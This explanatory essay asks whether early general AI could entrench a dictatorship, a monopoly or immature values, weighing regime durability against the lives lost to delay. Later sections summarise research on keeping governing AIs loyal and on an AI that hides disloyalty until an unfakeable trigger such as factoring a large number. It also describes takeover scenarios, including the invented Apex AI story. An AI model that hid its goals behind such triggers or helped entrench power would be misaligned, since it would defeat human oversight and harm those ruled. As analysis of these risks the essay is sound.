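# Could early general AI do more harm than good by entrenching a dictatorship, a monopoly or immature values?

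## What would it mean for early general AI to do more harm than good?

General AI (AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that 170,000 people now die every day, and expects superintelligence to be able to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. The same AI could also do the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, whose cooperation rulers have needed until now. So AI that can cure most diseases may arrive before institutions can stop its owners from keeping power forever. A delay would give people time to build better institutions, if they used it, but many people the AI could have saved would die in the meantime.

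How much a ruler could do with general AI depends partly on how it is defined. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses the definition above, which includes physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) only requires AI to outperform at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such AI could design drugs or run a ministry, but its owner would still need police, soldiers or robots to patrol the streets.

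The debate grew out of an argument about speed and safety. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that a utilitarian should care far more about whether humanity reaches a vast future than about how soon. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), asked whether totalitarian regimes had fallen for reasons that future technology could remove. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, listed permanent dystopia alongside extinction as a way humanity could lose its potential. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) warned that advanced AI could lock in one set of moral values for thousands of years. Bostrom's 2026 paper returned to the question of speed, but counted only the interests of existing people.

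### What lock-in is

Lock-in is an event that settles some important feature of the long-run future and leaves it very unlikely to change. There are two main ways to define it precisely, one based on the ability to change the future and the other on uncertainty about it. For Ord, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". For Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a feature locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

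Finnveden and colleagues judge an institution's stability by the forecast of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. Without such a standard, uncertainty would mean whatever people happen to be unsure of, and a good forecast would count as lock-in just because it made its readers more certain.

Ord's wording seems to exclude a world whose dictator could free everyone tomorrow with one order but never will, because change is possible there, at least for the dictator. Yet that world is close to the central case that people fear. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, raises this objection against any definition that rests on impossibility. Finnveden and colleagues make the related point that "impossible to change" means impossible for someone,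 and it is hard to say what options are open to a being whose makers designed it to dislike certain changes.

As MacAskill points out, Finnveden and colleagues' own definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant", so there is no clear line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it also doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from the stability of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to change its mind. The definition is also so broad that it counts human extinction as lock-in.

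The uncertainty definition is still more useful for comparing earlier AI with later AI, because the comparison is about probabilities. It also covers events that shape the long-term future without making anything permanent. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after aligned superintelligence. Either country's government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country came to dominate could still affect how good the far future is likely to be. Ord's wording better captures why people object to such an arrangement, which is that those who live under it cannot get out.

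Some lock-in could be good. Few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery, for example. Finnveden and colleagues suggest enshrining some basic human rights, and argue that a degree of stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever taking hold. They are drawn to institutions that can be changed only through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But much the same methods would enforce a bad rule. In its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. The Romans would presumably have locked in slavery, even if they had followed their best moral judgment.

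### Dictatorship, monopoly and immature values

Authoritarian lock-in locks in rule by one person or a small group that answers to no one else. In a permanent monopoly, one company, or a few acting together, gets so far ahead that no rival or government can check it. Value lock-in locks in a narrow set of moral or political values among everyone who holds power. Those values are immature if people lock them in before having time to examine them. Each of these outcomes can happen without the others, but writers often don't distinguish between them. The blog Cold Takes, for instance, has a single definition of lock-in that covers both who is in power and which ideologies dominate.

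Suppose an army builds AI systems that obey the president personally instead of the law, one of the dangers 80,000 Hours lists. The president uses them to cancel elections, and after that nobody can remove her or the heirs she chooses. That is a dictatorship but not necessarily a monopoly, since a dozen AI companies may still compete for her contracts. Her values may not be fixed either. She might take up a religion at fifty and drop it at seventy, and the state would follow her both times. Finnveden and colleagues describe such a regime as stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions.

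To illustrate monopoly, 80,000 Hours tells a story about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex's AI becomes able to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under one council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, forecast collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 executives at Apex and its merger partner could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, and no coup ever takes place. In a variant of the story, no single person would be in charge, because control could sit with a board whose members come and go and agree on little beyond the company's interests.

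Immature values could become entrenched without a dictator or a monopolist. MacAskill expects that most new minds after AGI will be AIs, whose preferences people will choose, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He suggests that moral progress may depend on newcomers whose opinions are not too tightly controlled as they grow up. Fifty democracies could each pass the moral views of the day on to citizens who will never question them. This would not be value lock-in in the strict sense if those views differed widely, but any blind spot that all fifty shared, such as about which digital minds deserve moral concern, would be locked in.

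Much of the writing on this subject leaves out that last case. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that the group use it to disempower a majority of people, and that the disempowerment become entrenched. Dictatorships and monopolies can meet this definition, but the fifty democracies cannot, because no small group has disempowered the majority. Stead and Hobbs do discuss value lock-in, but as one way a group that already has power could keep it.

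The differences matter for policy because a remedy for one outcome can make another more likely. 80,000 Hours gives the example of stronger government oversight of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Changing the amount of oversight would do little to correct a mistake that officials, executives and voters all share.

### Why alignment does not remove the problem

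Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers or controllers intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against an all-or-nothing view of alignment held by many people who expect superintelligence. On that view, either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or it succeeds and the AI then solves the remaining problems. The paper's list of remaining problems includes "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence.

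By definition, an aligned AI pursues what its controllers intend, so if they intend to rule forever, it will work toward that. Finnveden and colleagues explain that this would be new, because today a ruler can delegate only to other people, who have wishes of their own, such as to survive or to rise in status. An officer may refuse to fire on a crowd. If developers understood well enough how to give an AI particular goals, they could build systems whose only goals are the ruler's.

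Successful alignment might even make a human takeover more likely. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI they do not trust, in case it turns on them. Reliable alignment would remove that worry.

Developers could partly answer this concern by training AI to follow the law rather than a person's orders, which 80,000 Hours lists among the promising safeguards. The question then becomes who writes the law and who can amend it. MacAskill describes an AGI that enforces a constitution indefinitely, and whether it would protect people or imprison them depends on what the constitution says.

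Another reply is that aligned superintelligence could help design better institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that it could solve some of the problems, but argues that others will arrive before it does. Some solutions also have to come before an intelligence explosion, the very fast AI progress that results when AI does the work of improving AI. An agreement to share power is one of them, because a company or country that is already far ahead has much less reason to sign.

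### Worse than what?

Early general AI would do more harm than good if it were worse in expectation than the same technology arriving later, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. This is easily confused with asking whether early general AI would be worse than never building general AI, and the two comparisons can give opposite answers.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom treats whether to develop general AI and when to develop it as separate questions. He starts with a simple model in which the choice is now or never, then considers timing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation and, separately, when to have it. The best time depends on things like whether a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available.

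Suppose, using invented numbers, that general AI would carry a 10 percent chance of permanent dictatorship if it arrived today and a 6 percent chance if it arrived ten years later. Someone choosing between having it now and never having it must weigh the full 10 percent risk against all the benefits it would ever bring, while someone choosing between now and ten years from now must weigh a difference of 4 percentage points against ten years of lost benefits. A person could therefore consistently think that general AI is worth having and that it is coming too soon.

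Now suppose the chance would still be 10 percent after the wait. Then the delay gives no protection, however terrible the dictatorship. Even if lock-in is likely, anyone who cites it as a reason for delay must still show that waiting would lower the risk by enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime.

Lock-in could also happen without general AI. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan worried about brain scans that expose doubters within a ruling party, genetic screening for loyalty, and drugs that keep a tyrant alive. None of these requires a machine that can do every human job. Finnveden and colleagues add that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance passes one half after about 700 years.

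### Whose lives count

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about delay, because they disagree about whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, count. On the impersonal view, all future lives count, including those that exist only because of our choices. A cure that comes in time for a seventy-year-old woman matters on both views, but the chance for trillions more people to exist matters only on the impersonal view.

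Bostrom's 2003 paper shows that how long a delay is justified for the sake of safety depends on which form of utilitarianism one accepts. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future is billions of years long, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. An impersonal utilitarian should therefore put safety first almost regardless of the delay. But a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that some people will die of old age during the delay and get nothing from the safer future.

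Bostrom's argument concerns existential risks, which he defines as outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent dictatorship could fit the definition, but only if it were bad enough. Ord has in mind a civilization locked into a form "with little or no value", and a permanent regime could be much milder than that. 80,000 Hours grants that AI might create so much wealth that people with no political power would live better than the richest people do today, if their rulers allowed it, but does not find this very reassuring.

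On the person-affecting view, a sick person whom such a regime cured might well be better off overall. On the impersonal view, the loss is the difference between the future under the regime and the best future it prevented, which could be enormous even if nobody went hungry. Lock-in is still serious on the person-affecting view, because if the new medicine gave people now alive centuries of extra life, they would spend those centuries under the regime.

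People alive today also differ in their interest in waiting. Bostrom points out in a 2026 paper that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early arrival. Many eighty-year-olds would die during a ten-year delay that a healthy twenty-year-old would probably survive.

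## What does a year of delay cost in lives and welfare?

Bostrom uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Other counts are similar. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *The top 10 causes of death*, puts the total for 2023 at 61 million. Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, put it at 60.1 million. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in the regularly updated *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give a United Nations figure of 63 million for 2025 and expect the number to keep rising for decades as the world's population ages.

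The number of lives lost to a year's delay depends on how many of that year's 62 million deaths general AI would prevent, and how many of those something else would have prevented anyway. The loss would be below 62 million, because even excellent medicine would not save everyone.

### What people die of

Noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer, diabetes and dementia caused 74 percent of all deaths in 2023, up from 58 percent in 2000, according to *Public health round-up*, a news column on WHO's latest estimates. Heart disease killed 9.5 million people, stroke 6.8 million and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease common among smokers, 3.6 million, according to Népszava's *A szívkoszorúér-betegség maradt a világ legnagyobb gyilkosa, milliók halnak bele* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report on the same estimates.

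Most people who die are no longer young. Of the 60.1 million deaths that Schumacher and colleagues counted, 4.67 million, about 8 percent, were of children under five. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported from the same study that the average age at death rose from 46.4 in 1990 to 62.9 in 2023.

New discoveries would help most with diseases that doctors can't yet cure, which include most of what kills old people. They would do less for children who die of measles, because a vaccine has existed since the 1960s and these children had no clinic to give it to them. Better medicine wouldn't stop wars, murders or car crashes, though Bostrom thinks superintelligence could also reduce deaths from accidents and suicidal depression.

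Suppose that mature AI medicine would prevent 60 percent of all deaths. This figure is an assumption, not a forecast. If the medicine prevented only deaths from noncommunicable disease, it would have to prevent about four-fifths of them to reach 60 percent. If it prevented only half of them, it would prevent 37 percent of all deaths.

### How fast could the cures come?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that "powerful AI" would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work, though it has no body. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated the definition and wrote that such AI could be one or two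 years away. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing these forecasts.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that biology is short of talented researchers, and that AI could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others have finished.

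His list of likely results includes prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, and that medicine could probably prevent Alzheimer's disease but might not repair the brains of people who already have it. He admits he used no rigorous method to draw up the list.

Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to show that a cancer drug adds a few months of life. A drug with a large effect needs less testing. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, for example. He allows about a year per drug.

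Drugs that AI has helped to find are not yet being developed that fast. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, which then spent longer in early trials alone than Amodei allows for the whole process. This one case doesn't disprove his estimate, which assumes much more capable AI and much more effective drugs. But treatments for aging could take even longer to test because, as he acknowledges, aging takes decades.

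Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because many treatments must pass long trials and then take time to spread around the world. Poor access to health care would slow that spread. WHO reports that its index of health service coverage rose only from 68 to 71 between 2015 and 2023, and that health costs caused financial hardship for a quarter of the world's people. Amodei is less confident that AI can overcome poverty and corruption than that it can invent cures. He also expects some people to refuse treatments that work.

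### Why a slow rollout doesn't make delay cheaper

A one-year delay matters as much when the new medicine takes ten years to reach everyone as when it reaches everyone at once, provided that the delay pushes everything that follows back by a year.

Suppose again that the medicine would eventually prevent 60 percent of 62 million annual deaths, and that its use spreads evenly over ten years. It prevents 6 percent of deaths in the first year, 12 percent in the second, and so on up to 60 percent in the tenth. If it arrives a year later, it prevents nothing in the first year instead of 6 percent, 6 percent in the second instead of 12, and 54 percent in the tenth instead of 60. The difference is 6 percentage points, or about 3.7 million lives, in each of the ten years, for a total of about 37 million. From the eleventh year on, the delay makes no difference.

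The same result follows from a sum. If *D* people die each year without the medicine, and it prevents a share *f*(*n*) of those deaths in its *n*th year, then a one-year delay causes *D* × [*f*(*n*) − *f*(*n* − 1)] extra deaths in year *n*. Adding these up cancels the intermediate terms and leaves *D* times the final share. The delay therefore causes as many extra deaths as the medicine prevents in a full year once its benefit is mature. How quickly the medicine spreads affects when the extra deaths occur, but not how many there are.

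The example assumes that nobody uses the extra year to prepare. If regulators used it to speed up trials and governments used it to build clinics, so that the rollout took nine years instead of ten, the medicine would be in full use by the tenth year, as it would have been without the delay. The number of lives lost to the delay would then fall to about 19 million.

### What else lowers the figure

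Medicine would keep improving during a delay. Scimex, a science news service, reports that the world's age-adjusted death rate has fallen 67 percent since 1950, or about 1.5 percent a year. Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues (2025), in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, found large falls since 1990 in death rates from heart disease and stroke. Much of the remaining death and disability could be prevented without a scientific breakthrough. Researchers cited by Scimex say that tackling risks such as obesity and high blood sugar could prevent nearly half of all death and disability. However, WHO finds that progress against early deaths from noncommunicable disease has slowed significantly since 2015.

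Existing AI would also keep helping during a delay, depending on what the delay forbids. A ban on training more capable models would still let biologists use AlphaFold, whose creators won a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. If ordinary medicine and existing AI prevented a quarter of the deaths that general AI would otherwise have prevented, a year's delay would cause 28 million extra deaths instead of 37 million.

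A treatment for aging that was developed without general AI would make waiting for general AI much less harmful. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting fifty years for general AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if general AI is still decades away, but doesn't put a probability on it. That is a significant gap, because the harm from delay depends heavily on what medicine could achieve without general AI.

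The harm from a delay also depends on how much longer the people saved would live. An 80-year-old man whom AI medicine saves from a heart attack may die of cancer at 83. The example counts him as one of the 37 million, though the delay would take only three years from him. Counting years of life is more informative. If each of the 37 million would have gained ten years, the delay would take away 370 million years of life, or a little over two weeks for each of the 8.2 billion people alive.

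The answer is very different if AI could stop aging. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a roughly 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and Bostrom calculates that someone who kept that risk permanently would live about 1,400 more years on average. If each of the 37 million would have gained that much, a year's delay would mean losing more than six years of life per person alive. Most of those years lie centuries ahead, so someone who discounted future years at 3 percent a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, would value the loss at less than two months per person.

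### Illness and poverty

A count of deaths leaves out suffering that doesn't kill people. Amodei points out that addiction, depression, schizophrenia and similar conditions leave hundreds of millions of people with a very low quality of life. He expects powerful AI to lead to ways to cure or prevent most mental illness within the same five to ten years. For someone who has been severely depressed since her teens, a year's delay might not change how long she lives, but it could mean another year of depression.

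The reasoning about the rollout also applies to income. Amodei puts yearly output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If general AI eventually doubled both, and incomes then leveled off, a year's delay would cost the average person in sub-Saharan Africa $2,000 and the average American $75,000. The smaller loss would probably matter more, because it could mean going hungry. Amodei is hopeful but not confident that AI will bring poor countries unprecedented growth, and even if it does, a dictator could keep the gains.

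In Bostrom's models, the best date to launch AGI hardly changes if life afterward is a thousand times better than life today instead of a few times better. Once the future looks good enough, the chance of surviving to see it matters most.

### Who pays for waiting

Bostrom thinks the poor, like the old and the sick, should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if general AI goes badly and more to gain if it goes well. He finds that people in poor countries also have less time to wait, since they have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

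Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A government that accepted this view would probably want general AI sooner than one that gave everyone's interests equal weight.

It isn't obvious, however, that a 90-year-old with little time left is worse off than a 10-year-old, because she has already had 80 more years. Bostrom denies that this weakens her claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless one of them gets the only dose of a therapy that would extend life to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people now about 80 probably do worst on that measure, because today's children will benefit from decades of further medical progress. Giving extra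 weight to shorter lives would therefore still favor speed there, though he is unsure about poor countries, where many children die very young.

The objection that most favors waiting is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Anyone who believed this would give priority to the young and accept a significantly longer delay. Bostrom replies that extra years after seventy seem worth little because old age now so often brings pain, loneliness and declining abilities, much of which AI medicine might remove. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for being in excellent health. Over two-thirds of them would trade a month or less.

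The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health. It has less bearing on the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise not reach a normal lifespan. That view rests on fairness, so it could be right even if old people enjoyed their extra years as much as anyone.

Old people don't always want what would be best for themselves alone, either. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, though they might want AI sooner to help her. Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

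A slow rollout also changes which people a delay would harm. If new treatments took fifteen years to reach a village in a poor country, an 80-year-old there would probably die before they arrived, with or without an extra year's delay. The delay would be more likely to kill a 65-year-old neighbor.

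## Could general AI make a regime permanent?

Much of the case for delaying general AI rests on the fear of a permanent dictatorship, though one that collapses after thirty years can also do terrible harm. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) write in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* that "all political regimes eventually die." General AI could change this only if it removed the things that have brought regimes down.

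### How regimes have ended

Djuve and colleagues catalogued more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other territories between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, that determine who gets and keeps power. Regimes most often ended through coups or through changes guided by the people in power, as when an elected president seizes dictatorial powers or a dictator allows free elections. Breakdowns were more common in poor countries, in bad economic times, and in regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features.

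Dictatorships often survive the removal of the dictator. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), studied the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and ran the country in much the same way. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, as in Iran in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah.

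How long regimes appear to last depends partly on how researchers count them. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Shahs as one regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues divide the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the years and countries that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes, including democracies, and Djuve and colleagues count 925. Under either method, one autocratic regime can replace another, so autocracy has been more durable than figures on how often regimes fall suggest.

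Dictatorships also last longer than they used to. Democracy Digest quotes an estimate by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 since. But 44 authoritarian regimes still fell between 2000 and 2017, according to Frantz and Wright in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. Protests brought down ten of them, and another 19 lost power through elections.

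*AGI and Lock-in* sorts the causes of past instability into four groups: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and rebellion from within. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Rebellions have succeeded when soldiers and officials joined them or stood aside, or when the rebels were strong enough to defeat a regime whose supporters stayed loyal.

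Bryan Caplan, in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, attributes change in totalitarian regimes mainly to succession and the example of freer countries. Such regimes try to remake human nature as well as stay in power. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping gave Chinese farmers back control of their work. Senior officials also lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in free countries were richer and happier.

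A totalitarian state could try to protect its future leaders from such doubts by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it couldn't borrow foreign ideas, and would eventually become so weak that its neighbors could overthrow it at little risk. Caplan thinks a totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma. It would have no neighbors, so it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

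He gives a 5 percent chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and he did not base them on general AI. They are most useful for comparison, and on his view political unification makes lasting totalitarianism 250 times more likely.

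Succession seems to matter less in ordinary dictatorships. *When Dictators Die* (2016) reported that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older, but predicted that their deaths would probably leave their systems in place. According to Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup considers whether this is because medicine has improved or because dictators have become harder to remove.

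### Storing what the founders wanted

Early arguments that AI could make a regime permanent were short on detail. Holden Karnofsky called his own "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*. Finnveden and colleagues argue much more fully that it would be feasible, but they say little about how likely it is. They assume that general AI exists and that one institution, such as a world government, has economic and military power that nobody can challenge. The AI only has to be about as capable as a human.

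Such an institution would need a lasting record of what its founders wanted. A written constitution leaves too much out. The Bible still influences the world, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about embryo research. An AI could answer new questions. The founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with it until it reliably gave the answers they would have given. If scientists learned how to copy a human brain into a computer, the founders could even store copies of their own brains.

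The stored mind would also have to survive small hardware faults. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the result is wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, it happens about once in a hundred million. In general, with 2*k* + 1 copies, at least *k* + 1 have to fail, so for a small failure rate *p* the chance of error is roughly proportional to *p* raised to the power *k* + 1. Engineers can protect calculations similarly, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

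This works only if the copies fail independently. An earthquake that destroys a data center destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would store copies around the world and replace any it lost. Then only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that rate stayed constant, the average wait for such a disaster would be a million years. An AI civilization could probably survive most of these disasters, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sunlight crops need. Computers don't need crops and can run on nuclear power.

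### Keeping the AI loyal

Copying a mind perfectly does little to make a regime permanent if the mind changes once it starts work. Any AI that governs has to learn about the world, and what it learns might alter its goals. An AI official that spent forty years reading petitions from prisoners might begin to take their side. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because the computer would be working as it should.

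Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking such an AI against the original. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution would start an unchanged copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. Because the explanation could influence the answer, the institution would start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them debate the answer. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

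AI systems that do routine work could return to an earlier, thoroughly tested state every day or every hour. In jobs that require long experience, such as scientific research, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. These copies might not understand every detail, but they could block anything that looked dangerous to the institution.

Testing might not expose a disloyal AI, because it could behave perfectly until it received a signal that its testers couldn't fake. The signal could be the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI whenever it receives a kind of input it has never seen, and examining its internal workings for hidden plans. There is no reliable way to do the second yet. They point out that a team at OpenAI needed a lot of work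 to understand a small part of one neural network in detail, but they think that many copies of a human-level AI could eventually do the same for a whole network, if the institution chose designs that were easy to understand.

A dominant institution would find AI alignment easier than today's AI companies do. It could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban any faster, less safe competing AI. Its AI also wouldn't need to agree perfectly with its founders. A founder might prefer an AI that shared most of her values, and would keep them, to a line of human heirs who each changed a few.

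### Replacing the soldiers and watching everyone else

If AI systems loyal to a regime ran its army, police, power stations and tax office, a strike or mutiny by humans would no longer threaten its survival. People could still attack the regime, but they would face a much stronger opponent whose troops would never change sides.

Caplan doubts that cameras alone would make totalitarianism last longer, because the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without advanced technology. The real threat to the regime came from secret doubters in the party who might rise to the top. AI officials would remove that threat if they were reliably loyal, because the regime would no longer need to promote people whose private opinions it couldn't know.

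Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, then common in AI, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, constant surveillance would cost about $88,000 a year per person, or about $700 trillion for all 8.2 billion people. That is several times what the whole world produces in a year, and there were far too few chips to do it. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Ten years of progress would reduce the bill to about $120 trillion at the slower rate and $2.4 trillion at the faster one.

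A regime could probably stay in power with much less control. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might not even have to censor criticism, since complaints don't threaten rulers whose soldiers can't be persuaded to turn on them. Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about hacking. A single worldwide system might have a flaw that let an attacker disable all of it at once. Disabling everything at once would be harder in a world of many separate governments.

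### How confident Finnveden and colleagues are

They call the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption "solid". They are somewhat less certain that AI can be both aligned and free of drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but cannot rule out every source of drift.

Their confidence also depends on how long the regime has to last. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by banning all change. To last for trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable, which requires some technological progress. It might also meet equally strong aliens or an unpredicted physical event. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They put the probability that this is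 feasible at "at least 20%".

That 20 percent estimate applies as much to a stable democracy as to a dictatorship. It is not the probability of a trillion-year dictatorship, which would also require somebody to gain control of the world, want permanent rule and carry out the plan competently.

### Long lives, designed citizens and distant stars

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds ways a regime could last even without an AI that enforces the founders' instructions. For example, its rulers might not die. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could have continued indefinitely unless outsiders interfered.

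Rulers could also choose what their successors and subjects want, if most of them are AIs that people design. MacAskill thinks people in a future dictatorship would be more likely to support the regime than to secretly hate it, because someone would have designed them that way. A ruler who knew that nobody would ever rebel would not need secret police. Such a regime would be less violent than Stalin's, but it would also lack the people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

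Living people might also change themselves. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party official could prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. Some people would then have no reason to undo the change, such as someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to. MacAskill expects that ordinary social pressure could lead many people, not just extremists, to make such changes. If they also held power and lived for thousands of years, their early choices could shape everything that followed.

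His last addition is that defenders may eventually gain a permanent advantage in war. Defense has sometimes been easier than attack, as in the age of castles or in the trenches of the First World War, but each time attackers eventually found a way to overcome the defenses. That might stop happening once people have made every important military invention. If defenders also have the advantage between stars, whoever first settles a star system could keep it forever. MacAskill calculates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Space settlement could therefore start surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, and a rule such as "finders keepers" would favor whoever was most powerful at the time. The division of territory could become permanent even if no single ruler controlled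 everything.

A regime doesn't need all of this technology at the start. If it can secure its position for ten years, it can use that time to develop ways to hold on for another twenty, and use those twenty years to prepare for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

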